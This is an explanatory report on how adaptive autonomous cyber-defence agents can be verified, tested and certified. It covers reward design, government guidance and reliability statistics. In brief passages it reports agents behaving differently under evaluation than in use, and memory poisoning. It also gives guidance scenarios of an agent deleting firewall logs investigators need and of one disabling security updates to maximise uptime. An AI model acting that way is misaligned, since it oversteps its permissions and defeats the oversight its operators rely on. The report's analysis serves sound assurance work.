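# Verifying autonomous cyber systems that change during use

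## Adaptive autonomous cyber systems and what it means to verify them

An adaptive autonomous cyber system is software that acts on computer networks without a person approving each action, and whose behaviour can change after its release. Such systems cut infected machines off from a network, disable stolen accounts, repair faulty code, or probe a network for weaknesses before an attacker does. Their appeal is speed. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) describes intruders who get from first reconnaissance to stolen data within minutes. An analyst who has to read and think about an alert before acting will often be too late. But that speed also means a wrong action takes effect before anyone has looked at it. A company that lets software switch off its machines will want to know beforehand that the software uses that power properly, and will still do so after the software, the network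 or the attackers change.

In *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) call a system autonomous if it makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision. They grade systems by level of autonomy, up to full autonomy, where no human ever needs to step in. They treat the scope of autonomy, meaning how much the system may do, separately. Software that can only disable user accounts, but does so without supervision, has a narrow scope and a high level of autonomy.

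### The kinds of system

Automatic response products are already on sale. Microsoft's Defender security suite includes one called automatic attack disruption. It combines signals from machines, email and user accounts into a single incident, works out which machines and accounts the attacker controls, and contains or disables them while the attack is still going on. Staff can undo every action afterwards but do not approve it first. Microsoft's settings page explains that this holds even for groups of machines on the "semi" automation level. A rival product from the security company Darktrace holds users and devices to their usual patterns of activity. Darktrace's *The age of algorithms* attributes this to a "constantly refined understanding" of what is normal, so by the company's account the product keeps learning while in use.

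Academic work has concentrated on defender agents, which are programs that choose defensive actions on a network, and mostly on agents trained by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program has no hand-written rules for how to act. It tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts itself until its choices earn a high total. The result is a policy, the learned rule for picking the next action from what the program observes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Palmer, Parry and colleagues, 2023), a policy π assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each state, and the goal of training is to find the π with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, up to the last step. The terms r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count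 for less.

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 25 specialists, describes how researchers usually turn network defence into such a problem. A defender agent (called blue in the literature) faces an attacker agent (red), sometimes among simulated users (green). The defender may observe only one bit per machine, showing whether a detector has found a compromise. A typical reward scheme deducts 2 points when a machine is compromised and 1 point when the agent restores a machine, and adds 0.1 when the agent leaves things alone. Training normally takes place in a simulator, a simplified software model of a network, because the agent learns from mistakes that nobody wants on a working network.

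The number of possible actions grows quickly, so a tester cannot try every action in every situation. Palmer and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages firewall rules. Each rule has six fields, such as source address, destination address and port, and even a fairly small network has thousands of possible combinations.

Du and Kiekintveld trained their defender directly on an emulated company network of eight machines instead of in a simulator. The network ran real software, with scripted attackers and artificial users. Every five seconds, the defender received the number of alerts on each machine, whether the machine was up, and whether anyone had touched a decoy. It had to infer from this whether a machine was compromised, and an administrator's routine health check produced the same port scan as an intruder exploring the network. At each step it could isolate a machine, reboot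 it, log more detail, plant a decoy, or wait. After three days of training on one graphics processor, its losses were about half those of two standard reinforcement-learning methods given the same amount of computing.

As *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes, an agent built on a large language model starts with general knowledge from the model's training on text. It runs the model in a loop of planning, acting and reviewing, with a memory and a set of software tools. Its advantages over reinforcement learning, according to *COHORT* (2026), are that it can explain its actions in words and carries over more easily from one network to another. But it also produces free text, which is hard to connect to a firewall. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) therefore accepts only reports in a fixed format that request an action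 from a permitted list. In 18 trials against an imitation of a ransomware attack, 13 ended with the attack blocked and contained, and in one the agent validly chose to do nothing. In the other four, the check that keeps out unlisted actions rejected the model's report because of its format, which is a real drawback for a defender during an attack.

Products of this general type have left the trial stage. In November 2026, Kovacs reported in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* that Microsoft had made a platform of cooperating attack and defence agents generally available.

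Other systems search for flaws in software and repair them. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year competition for fully automatic ones. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the final, the entrants' systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, submitting patches in 45 minutes on average at a cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026) describes Shirudo, a tool that OpenAI and the network company Cisco released in November 2026. Its agents write small "shields" that block an attack on a running Linux system until a proper patch arrives. An operator approves each shield before it goes live, so Shirudo falls just outside the definition of an autonomous system. Without that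 approval it would meet the definition, even if its code-writing stayed the same.

### How behaviour changes after release

The most obvious change is an update to the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output. Du and Kiekintveld's defender refits its internal model of the network it defends throughout training, and a company could continue such training for as long as the agent is in service. When ordinary software changes, an engineer can read the changed lines, but retraining may shift millions of weights slightly, and the policy may then act differently in situations unrelated to the new data. In the worst version of this, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, new learning overwrites an old skill.

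An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same, if its memory, its prompt (the standing instructions in plain language) or its tools change. Each of the PocketAgents consists of three data files on top of a shared program, so editing a text file produces a different defender. Memory changes even if nobody edits it, because it accumulates as the agent works. Lazer and colleagues list memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets false entries into the agent's memory, among the risks. A check that the model file is still the approved one would pass in all these cases.

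Sometimes the supplier replaces the model. Microsoft maintains the models behind attack disruption through continuous engineering "rather than a single static release point". New detectors first run in an audit mode and then go out to customers in stages. This is careful practice and probably benefits most customers, but a customer who tested the product in March may be running a different version in June.

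Finally, the system may stay identical in every respect while the network or the attacker changes. Du and Kiekintveld's two scripted attackers show how much this can matter. One abandons a machine at the first sign of a decoy, while the other tolerates suspicious signs if the prize looks good enough. Cheap decoys work very well on the cautious attacker and do little against the greedy one, so a frozen policy that relies on decoys will succeed more or less often depending on who happens to be attacking that month. (Neither attacker learns from the defender. Real ones might.)

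The same thing happens to a published accuracy figure. Microsoft reports a confidence level of at least 99% for containment actions, by which it means its detectors' precision, the share of flagged assets that really are under attack. Suppose that out of 1,000 containments, 990 are right and 10 are wrong. If attacks become ten times rarer while false alarms continue at the same rate, there will be 99 correct containments and still 10 wrong ones, so precision will drop to 91% with no change to the software. Microsoft says it evaluates its detectors continuously, which is the right response to this problem, but a figure for all customers combined may not hold for a particular customer.

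Buyers of an autonomous cyber defence agent are paying partly for its ability to change after release. A company could prevent change by refusing every update and wiping the agent's memory each night, but it would then have a fixed defender against attackers who are free to adapt. When CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, and the Alan Turing Institute asked experts what a trustworthy autonomous defence needs, the answers included adaptability to new threats and the ability to work on networks that differ from the training environment.

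### Verification, validation and certification

Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means showing that the requirements and the system suit the real use. A system can pass verification but fail validation if its stated requirements are wrong for that use. Certification is formal approval for a stated use, and re-certification renews that approval after something relevant has changed. Fisher and colleagues describe certification as an independent body's finding that a system complies with the regulations, and note that this is a legal assessment, not a scientific one. A certificate is therefore only as informative as the evidence the certifying body asked for.

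All of these need written requirements. "It behaves as intended" can't be tested until somebody has written down the intention, and a reinforcement-learning agent's reward scheme may be the only record of it. In the earlier reward scheme, suppose that the 2-point penalty applies at every step during which a machine stays compromised. Restoring the machine loses 1.1 points, made up of the 1-point penalty and the forgone 0.1 for leaving things alone. Leaving it alone loses 2 × p × k points on average, where p is the chance that the machine is compromised and k is the number of steps left. (This assumes that restoring works at once, that later rewards count in full and that no new evidence comes in.) Restoring is therefore better whenever 2pk exceeds 1.1, which requires p to be above 55% with one step left, but only above 5.5% with ten.

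So a perfectly trained agent would interrupt somebody's work to restore a machine that is more than 90% likely to be healthy. This behavior follows from a few reward values and the length of a training episode, and nobody at the company decided that it was acceptable. Hicks and colleagues therefore advise developers to specify the problem, the constraints and the success criteria before they build anything.

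Whether a repair agent's patch counts as successful can depend on how the requirement is worded. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had two leading models of mid-2026 patch six complex real-world flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and made no erroneous change to the program's behaviour. The success rate was low by that standard. Some patches passed the tests but left the root cause in place, so they would have counted as successful if passing the tests had been the only requirement.

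### A defender agent for forty machines

A small example makes it easier to compare the different kinds of evidence. A company has 40 machines on its network, most of them staff computers. One is the login server, which checks everybody's password; when it is down, nobody can start work. A defender agent watches the alerts and may block traffic or switch machines off by itself. Its maker retrains it every week on that week's records and installs the new weights. The company has written down three requirements:

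- **R1:** The agent never switches off the login server, nor more than three machines an hour, without approval.
- **R2:** The agent contains most intrusions within 30 minutes.
- **R3:** The agent rarely shuts down a healthy machine.

R1 has counterparts in real products. In a Microsoft network, the closest equivalent of the login server is the domain controller. Sharon (2025), in *Automatic attack disruption*, explains that completely isolating a domain controller could disrupt the business, so Defender restricts only the functions the attacker is using. Microsoft's newer automatic isolation applies only to staff workstations, according to *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, a trackr.live blog post that draws on the company's documentation.

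R1 is also worded too narrowly. An agent that blocked all traffic to the login server would lock out the whole staff without switching anything off. Verification against R1 would not catch this, because the agent would comply fully. Validation should catch it, and the company's remedy is to define "switch off" as any action that takes a machine out of service. The words "most" and "rarely" also need to be replaced with numbers, which would probably differ between a hospital and a web shop.

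R1 concerns only the agent's own actions. Checking it requires knowing which machine is the login server, how many machines the agent has switched off in the past hour, and whether anyone gave approval. The check does not depend on whether there is an attack or who is behind it.

Whether an agent meets R2 and R3 also depends on how attackers and users behave. An agent could meet R2 against clumsy intruders but fail it against patient ones. It could meet R3 until the administrators start a new backup routine that looks like data theft. The two requirements also conflict. In Du and Kiekintveld's scenario, isolating the public web server early would have stopped the attack but disconnected everyone using the site, while doing nothing left the database open. Failures are also hard to count. For R3, somebody has to examine each machine afterwards to establish whether it was healthy, and intrusions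 that nobody notices are missing from the figures for R2.

The weekly update makes this worse. If the company suffers two real intrusions a year, and each is over within the week, at least 50 of the year's 52 versions will never face a real intrusion. They will have no record on R2, so any confidence in them has to come from earlier versions, tests, or an argument connecting the two. The defence company QinetiQ has demonstrated a test process for defender agents, but says acceptance frameworks still need to be developed.

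A test result describes one version of an agent on one network against the attackers the testers thought to include. No widely accepted method shows how much of that result still holds when the agent or the attackers change. There is also no agreed rule for how much new evidence a given change requires, or for when the agent should lose its powers until testers have gathered that evidence.

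## What experts and governments say is missing

The claim that there is no accepted way to verify an adaptive autonomous cyber system is based on the judgement of people who build, test and regulate such systems. It is hard to show in any other way that an accepted method doesn't exist, so it matters who these people are and exactly what they think is missing.

### The 2023 interviews

For *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2023), Lohn, Knack and colleagues interviewed 23 people in Britain, the US and Australia, including officials, academics, defence researchers, company staff and specialists in international law. They also searched the research literature and examined the code of some training environments. Georgetown's CSET and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, ran the project together, and each published an edition of the same study.

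The team found that nobody had yet put an autonomous cyber defence system into operational use, and they expected this to take years. They meant an ambitious system that plans its own actions across a whole network, from hardening machines to recovering from an attack. A product that only disables stolen accounts would probably not have counted. Even so, the finding is dated because Microsoft now sells a platform of cooperating attack and defence agents, though the obstacles have changed less.

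One obstacle was that agents fitted their training scenario too closely. They struggled when the attacker changed tactics or when the simulated network changed slightly. The shape of an agent's neural network fixed the number of machines it could watch and the actions it could take before training began, and it was unclear how to add to them later. A company with 40 machines that bought one more might have needed a new agent. (An agent built on a language model reads descriptions in text, so it should cope better with a 41st machine.)

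The study also set out requirements for a trustworthy system. An agent should adapt to new threats, work on unfamiliar networks, let its operators redirect or stop it, record its decisions and reasons, and supply enough data for people to follow events. Attackers should not be able to steal or compromise it. These requirements are sensible, but none has a numerical threshold. Without a time limit, for example, a maker could claim that an agent meets the stopping requirement even if it takes ten minutes to stop, during which it might shut down much of a network. Adaptability also makes the other requirements harder to verify, because the faster an agent adapts, the sooner its test results go out of date.

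Lohn and colleagues reported that developers need guidance on acceptance criteria and thresholds. An agent that waits for approval at every step loses its speed advantage. But wiping an employee's computer by mistake is serious, and even human defenders rarely have complete freedom to act. The team suggested levels of autonomy, like those for self-driving cars, based on how complex an action is and how much harm an error would do. Each level could have its own testing requirements. In 2023, companies rather than policymakers were setting the level of autonomy, and commercial secrecy made it hard for outsiders to judge their reasons.

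The study's 23 interviews are a small sample. People who work in a young field also have some incentive to say it needs more research, and the study recommended at least five years of assured research funding. It focused on reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence about today's language-model agents.

### A Pentagon guidebook on systems that keep learning

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government test teams, while the department's Directive 3000.09 sets policy on autonomy in weapons. The guidebook covers "dynamic learning", the department's term for a system modifying its own algorithm while in service, which the department considers not yet widespread. Because the system's abilities change as it learns, test results "provide only a snapshot of system performance and trustworthiness".

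The guidebook's example is a driverless vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. An observer might barely notice the change. Testers would have to find out whether the lesson was reasonable and how it affects the vehicle's mission on other brown ground. A defender agent could go wrong in a similar way. If it receives a penalty for wrongly isolating a machine during a night-time backup, it may learn to tolerate large transfers at night, when a thief might also copy files.

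The department also warns that a learning system may forget its training for rare but important situations if everyday use does not include them. The company with forty machines has this problem, because most of its weekly records contain no real intrusion. Unless the maker mixes in older attack data, most updates will teach the agent about networks that are not under attack.

The guidebook recommends nine methods for dynamic learning. Applied to the company's agent, they would look roughly like this:

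| Method | What it would mean for the agent |
|---|---|
| Continuous testing | Testers try out each version as it appears |
| Assurance cases | The company writes down why the agent is acceptable, with evidence for each step |
| Live, virtual and constructive testing | Tests combine real machines and people with simulated ones |
| AI model testing | Testers measure the learned component separately, on chosen data |
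| Adversarial testing | Testers attack the agent or try to mislead it |
| Post-acceptance testing | Testing goes on after the company has bought the agent |
| Cognitive instrumentation | The agent records its internal decision steps, so testers can see why it acted |
| Runtime assurance | A separate component watches the agent and can overrule it |
| Human-autonomy team performance | The company measures how well staff and agent work together |

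Formal verification, proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, is not among the nine. The department recommends it for a different problem, the billions or trillions of combinations of conditions that testers cannot try one by one. It doesn't say why it left formal verification off the list for dynamic learning, but a likely reason is that a proof about the system's weights does not cover the new weights after the system learns.

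The US Department of Defense limits the guidebook to military systems that act physically in the world, and excludes business systems that do not. An agent that protects an office network falls outside it, though one built into an unmanned vehicle might be covered as a component. A company could still use the methods, since none of them requires a vehicle, but it would have to decide how much testing is enough because the list of methods includes no pass mark.

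### Advice from six cyber agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance by six government agencies, two from the US and one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It mainly concerns agents built on language models. The agencies write that until evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should "assume that agentic AI systems may behave ...". They advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

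The agencies base this partly on the limits of current testing. Small changes in wording can alter the result of an evaluation, results vary between scenarios, and the tests reproduce real conditions only in part. These gaps can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". An agent may also behave differently during an evaluation than in real use. The same prompt may lead to different actions at different times, so an agent that handles an attack correctly in one test may not do so again.

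Some problems would remain even if the model were tested better. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install patches. Someone inside the organisation but outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to, deleting records that investigators might need. In another example, an agent with the goal of maximising uptime turns off security updates to avoid reboots. The agencies offer these as illustrations, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

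The advice is awkward to apply to a defender agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets. A strict reading would leave the company's agent with little to do by itself, while a looser one would let it isolate a staff computer, since somebody can reconnect the machine a few minutes later. The agencies leave this to each organisation, which is supposed to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so two careful companies could give identical agents quite different powers.

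Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army Cyber Institute reach a similar view in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*. They describe a "control deficit", in which technical robustness, operators' trust and governance have all fallen behind what agents can do. This is again expert judgement, based on their own structured analysis.

### Britain's Cyber Shield

In July 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published plans for Cyber Shield, a national defence in which red agents would probe important networks for weaknesses and blue agents would defend them in real time. The organisations that own the networks would keep control of the agents. The NCSC considers the evaluation of this kind of system immature.

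Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists the six functions that the Cyber Shield plan requires. The first is that users can run the agents at scale and be confident that the agents will make safe, reliable and significant changes in real time. This is close to a definition of successful validation, and the plan treats it as a goal not yet met. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC acknowledged that some functions need significant progress in research, and it set no timetable.

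In September, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, wrote in a blog post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, that an attacker's problems are mostly technical, such as whether an exploit exists for a particular flaw. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out the rest of the argument. An attacker's software gets a clear sign of success, because the exploit works or the malware "calls home", and automated tools handle such signals well. Defensive work often has no clear state of success. Also, a failed attack may achieve nothing, whereas a bad patch or firewall rule can break the live system it was meant to protect.

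The missing signal is a problem for verification as much as for automation. If the company's agent goes a month without an intrusion, it may have defended the network well, or nobody may have attacked. A tester who plants an attack knows the right answer, but the company doesn't know it during normal operation. This is a reason to expect the lack of a good verification method to last. The interviews and the joint guidance mostly give no such reason.

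Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. He writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a defender's mistake that brings down the company's IT, except that they could reprimand the person responsible for the mistake.

Even if a person has to answer for each action, somebody doesn't necessarily have to approve every one in advance. A manager can also answer for the decision to give an agent certain powers, as Microsoft's customers already do when they let its software contain machines without approval. Chismon's post includes a framework for judging which actions to automate, based on their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one staff computer does well on most of these criteria, while switching off the login server does badly. Predictability is the hardest to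 judge when an agent changes every week.

According to Martin, Chismon acknowledges that the problem of making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is still unsolved. The admission is more credible because it comes from an agency that is building such a system and has little to gain from saying so. But the NCSC also helped write the six-agency guidance, so the guidance, the Cyber Shield plan and Chismon's post are not independent opinions.

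### What "no accepted method" means

Some methods do exist, so "no method" is not literally true. The Pentagon lists nine, the six agencies recommend dozens of practices, and QinetiQ has worked on testing defender agents in a four-year research programme. A tester can use these to learn a good deal about one version of an agent on one network, but none provides an accepted way to work out how much of an earlier result still holds after an update. Continuous testing avoids the question by starting again each time. This is reasonable when tests are cheap and realistic, but the company cannot test the agent against a real intrusion every week.

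There is also no agreement on thresholds, and a government could not simply announce one, because the right threshold depends on the costs of mistaken and delayed shutdowns. Let p be the probability that a machine is compromised when the agent wants to shut it down, c the cost to the company of a mistaken shutdown, and d the cost of waiting for a person to approve the shutdown when the machine is compromised. If the person always decides correctly, acting at once is better on average when p × d is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means when p is above c / (c + d).

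Suppose that mistakenly shutting down a staff computer costs $200 in lost work, and that a delay costs $20,000 in stolen data. The agent should then act whenever p is above 1%. If mistakenly shutting down the login server costs $8,000, because nobody can work, and a delay still costs $20,000, the threshold rises to about 29%. Many managers would still refuse to let software take down the login server on a suspicion that is more likely wrong than right, and the company's rule R1 forbids it without approval, whatever the probability. Perhaps, like Chismon's board members, they mind an outage they cause themselves more than one an attacker causes.

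So the right threshold varies with local costs and attitudes to blame. Governments could still agree on how companies should set one. But a company that had settled on 29% would also need to know p for this week's version of the system on its own network, and last week's value of p may no longer apply.

It is also unclear who should decide. The Pentagon's guidebook and the six agencies' guidance are only advisory. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper on energy systems and smart grids, finds that regulation lacks key guardrails for autonomous defensive measures whose effects could cross borders or escalate a conflict. A government could fill this gap fairly quickly by giving the job to an existing regulator, but the regulator would then face the company's problem on a larger scale. Without a way to judge what an update has changed, it would have to demand a full retest every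 week or take the maker's word. The first gap, the lack of a way to carry evidence from one version to the next, is therefore the hardest to close.

### The case for deploying anyway

Waiting for a better method also carries risks. In November 2026, Britain's cyber agency warned in NCSC's *Cyber chief* of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The US government's March 2026 cyber strategy, quoted in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence, among other uses. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence*, joint guidance from August 2026, encourages defenders to use AI for analysis, prioritisation and decision-making, though this does not require letting it act alone.

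In the calculation above, faster attackers raise d, the cost of delay. If an intruder could do $100,000 of damage to the company while the agent waits for approval, the threshold for the login server would fall from 29% to about 7%. An agent that was too unreliable to trust last year could therefore be worth trusting this year, even if it has not improved. The US Department of Defense also counts excessive testing as a risk because it can delay useful capabilities. It warns that a system that does not learn may be easier for an enemy to exploit.

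Experts disagree about how much d has risen. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out that malware spread quickly and autonomously long before current AI systems. The WannaCry ransomware spread by itself within and between networks, reaching an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Experts also disagree about how autonomous attacks have become. Dotterrer and colleagues date the first documented autonomous attack to September 2025, but a statement that SecurityWeek quoted in July 2026 says that no attack had yet completed an entire intrusion fully autonomously. Both can be right if software carried out much of the 2025 attack and people did the rest.

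A company that decides against an autonomous agent can instead spend the money on fixing common security weaknesses. Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at the security firm CybaVerse, told Computer Weekly that organisations often have weak passwords, poorly enforced multi-factor login and badly configured systems. Fixing these reduces the damage an intruder can do, so responding faster brings less benefit. Chismon similarly advises organisations to keep improving their security in the traditional way and not wait for agents to protect them.

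The argument for autonomy is probably stronger for repairing software than for shutting down machines. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes a pilot of frontier models in government cyber defence, where the flaws the models found still had to go through the ordinary patching process. Prioritising, reviewing and writing patches could overwhelm the staff responsible. Autonomous repair is the Cyber Shield function that does not yet exist, and it becomes more valuable if models find flaws faster than staff can fix them.

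Some evidence can also come only from use. Because R2 and R3 depend on real attackers and staff, a company that insists on complete evidence before deployment may never get it. Official advice is to start with limited powers and extend them gradually. The company could let the agent recommend shutdowns for three months while staff make the decisions, and then allow it to isolate staff computers by itself. By then the company would have a useful record of good and bad recommendations, but it would also have installed about a dozen updates, so most of the record would come from earlier versions of the agent.

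## What testing and mathematical proof can establish

The company could test every version before installing it, or try to prove some of its properties mathematically, instead of relying on a record made mostly by earlier versions. Statisticians can calculate quite precisely how much testing a claim needs, but that much testing is difficult for a system that changes every week.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

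Suppose that each test run is one staged intrusion on a cyber range, a network of real or virtual machines built for tests. The agent fails the run if it doesn't contain the intrusion within 30 minutes. Let p be the probability that it fails. If the runs are independent of each other, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even a poor agent can be lucky, so the tester continues until an agent with a failure rate of p or more would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

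(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The tester can then claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. If a run takes two hours, one range fits 84 runs into a week, and the formula gives these figures:

| Claimed failure rate | Clean runs needed | Time on one range | Ranges needed to finish in a week |
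|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 2.4 days | 1 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 25 days | 4 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 days | 36 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 6.8 years | 357 |

A company with one range can therefore never claim a rate of 1 in 1,000 between two weekly updates. If all 84 of its runs are clean, they show only that the rate is below about 3.5%. With 36 ranges running in parallel, the company could make the 1-in-1,000 claim, but only for the kinds of attackers the tests include, and the last runs would finish just as the next version arrived. To finish in a day, the company would need 250 ranges.

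Whether a 3.5% failure rate is acceptable depends on how often the agent has to act. If a company has two real intrusions a year, an agent that fails to contain 3.5% of them would let one through about every 14 years, which many companies would accept for R2. R3 is harder because the agent can shut down a healthy machine at any moment. If wrong shutdowns happen at random, λ times a week on average, the chance of none in T weeks is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. A week without a wrong shutdown on one range therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the average is below about three a week. A clean week on each of 36 ranges would lower that limit to about one every twelve weeks, provided that the artificial users behave like the real staff.

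The demands are far greater where failures kill people. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used the same model of failure to calculate how long it would take to test software with a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. The expected time was over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failure.

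One suggestion is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. British nuclear guidance of the time never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand, however well it had done in tests. A company could similarly keep backups and a quick way to reconnect machines, so that it can tolerate a failure rate high enough to check by testing.

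The count becomes more complicated once a run fails. The maker will want to fix the fault and start again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) recounts an argument by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. If the agent fails at run 1,000, starting again takes 2,995 further clean runs, while keeping the failure takes about 3,740. (If the failure comes near the end of the series, starting again takes longer.)

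Testers can't simply trust the fix, because it may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. Retraining is a particularly risky fix because it also affects unrelated decisions.

### Attackers choose the inputs

The formula gives a failure rate for the mix of situations in the tests. That rate predicts failures in service only if the test cases statistically represent the mix the system meets there, which engineers call its operational profile. An engineer can find a telephone exchange's profile by counting calls, but a cyber agent's profile depends partly on intruders, who may choose whatever the agent handles worst.

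Suppose the agent never notices one particular trick, and 1 in 10,000 test attacks uses it. The failure rate in tests is 0.01%, and a full week of testing on 36 ranges, or 3,024 runs, has a 74% chance of never including the trick. But an attacker who discovers the trick will use it every time, which raises the agent's failure rate against that attacker to 100%. The 0.01% was statistically correct for the way attackers behaved before somebody found the trick, but it no longer applies once they change their behavior.

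The same objection applies to accuracy figures for learned components. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, warn that accuracy on a test set may overstate how well a component will perform in future, because using it as a prediction assumes that most future data will resemble past data. They consider this a particular problem in environments contested by an opponent.

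Running more copies of the same tests doesn't help much either, because their results are not independent. If the company's 3,024 runs use only ten attack scripts, and the agent nearly always does the same thing when it meets the same script, the company has in effect run ten tests. Even if the ten scripts are a fair sample of real attacks, ten tests without a failure support only a claim that the failure rate is below 26%. This example is extreme, but *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. The company would therefore learn more from new kinds of attack than from additional ranges.

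The company could also pay skilled people to look for the agent's weaknesses. That is probably a better use of a range than repeating the same scripts, but the formula does not apply to this kind of search. If the searchers find nothing in a week, the company learns that the agent is hard for those people to beat, but it still cannot calculate a failure rate.

Only real use provides the true profile, but Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that collecting enough real-world data for statistical results would mean operating systems for a long time before they are verified. They want engineers to break a requirement such as a maximum accident rate down into requirements for each part of the system, and then verify the parts. Engineers already do this with conventional machines, but they say the approach still has to evolve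 for systems that interpret what they observe and plan their own actions.

### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Test results are also weaker evidence when the tested version is no longer the one in service. Butler and Finelli assumed that the probability of failure stays constant, and noted that if it changes over time, testers need even more tests because they have to estimate it separately for each point in time. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that the international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use. Under that rule, the company's agent would have to start collecting evidence again every Monday. Salako and colleagues find the rule too harsh, since a small change rarely ruins a system.

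Pooling the results of all versions can limit their average failure rate, but it can't show that a particular version is as reliable as the average. If the company tests each of the year's 52 versions for a week on one range and all 4,368 runs finish without a failure, it can claim that the average failure rate is below 0.07%. The average would also be below 0.07% if 51 versions never failed and one failed in 3.5% of runs. A manager deciding about this week's version can't rule out that it is the one that fails.

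Another option is to trust the maker's process instead of the individual version. Littlewood and Strigini give (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the expected probability that a process will succeed next time, for an observer who knew nothing about it at first and has seen it succeed in all n attempts. After 51 good updates, the chance that the next one is bad is 1 in 53, or about one bad update a year. The formula assumes that every update has the same chance of success and that the company could tell that the first 51 were good, which it usually couldn't for R2.

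Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors use old evidence without giving it full weight. In ordinary Bayesian inference, assessors start with a complete probability distribution describing their beliefs about the failure rate and update it with test results, but few can justify such a distribution. In the conservative version, they commit only to a few statements they can defend and use the least favourable result among all the distributions that fit those statements.

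*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to a new system that replaces an old one. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the new system's expected failure rate could be as high as 11%, because in the worst case it always fails if either belief is wrong. Ten tests without a failure reduce this worst-case figure to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.104%. More tests cannot bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor claimed nothing better than 1 in 1,000 for the old system.

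For the company's 84 runs, the same formula gives an expected failure rate of at most about 0.15%. If the assessor knew nothing about the earlier version, 84 clean runs would give 1 in 86, or 1.2%. Evidence from the earlier version can reduce the figure by a factor of nearly eight if the assessor can justify being 90% sure that the update did no harm. Both figures are averages over the failure rates the assessor considers possible, so they are lower than the 95% limit of 3.5%.

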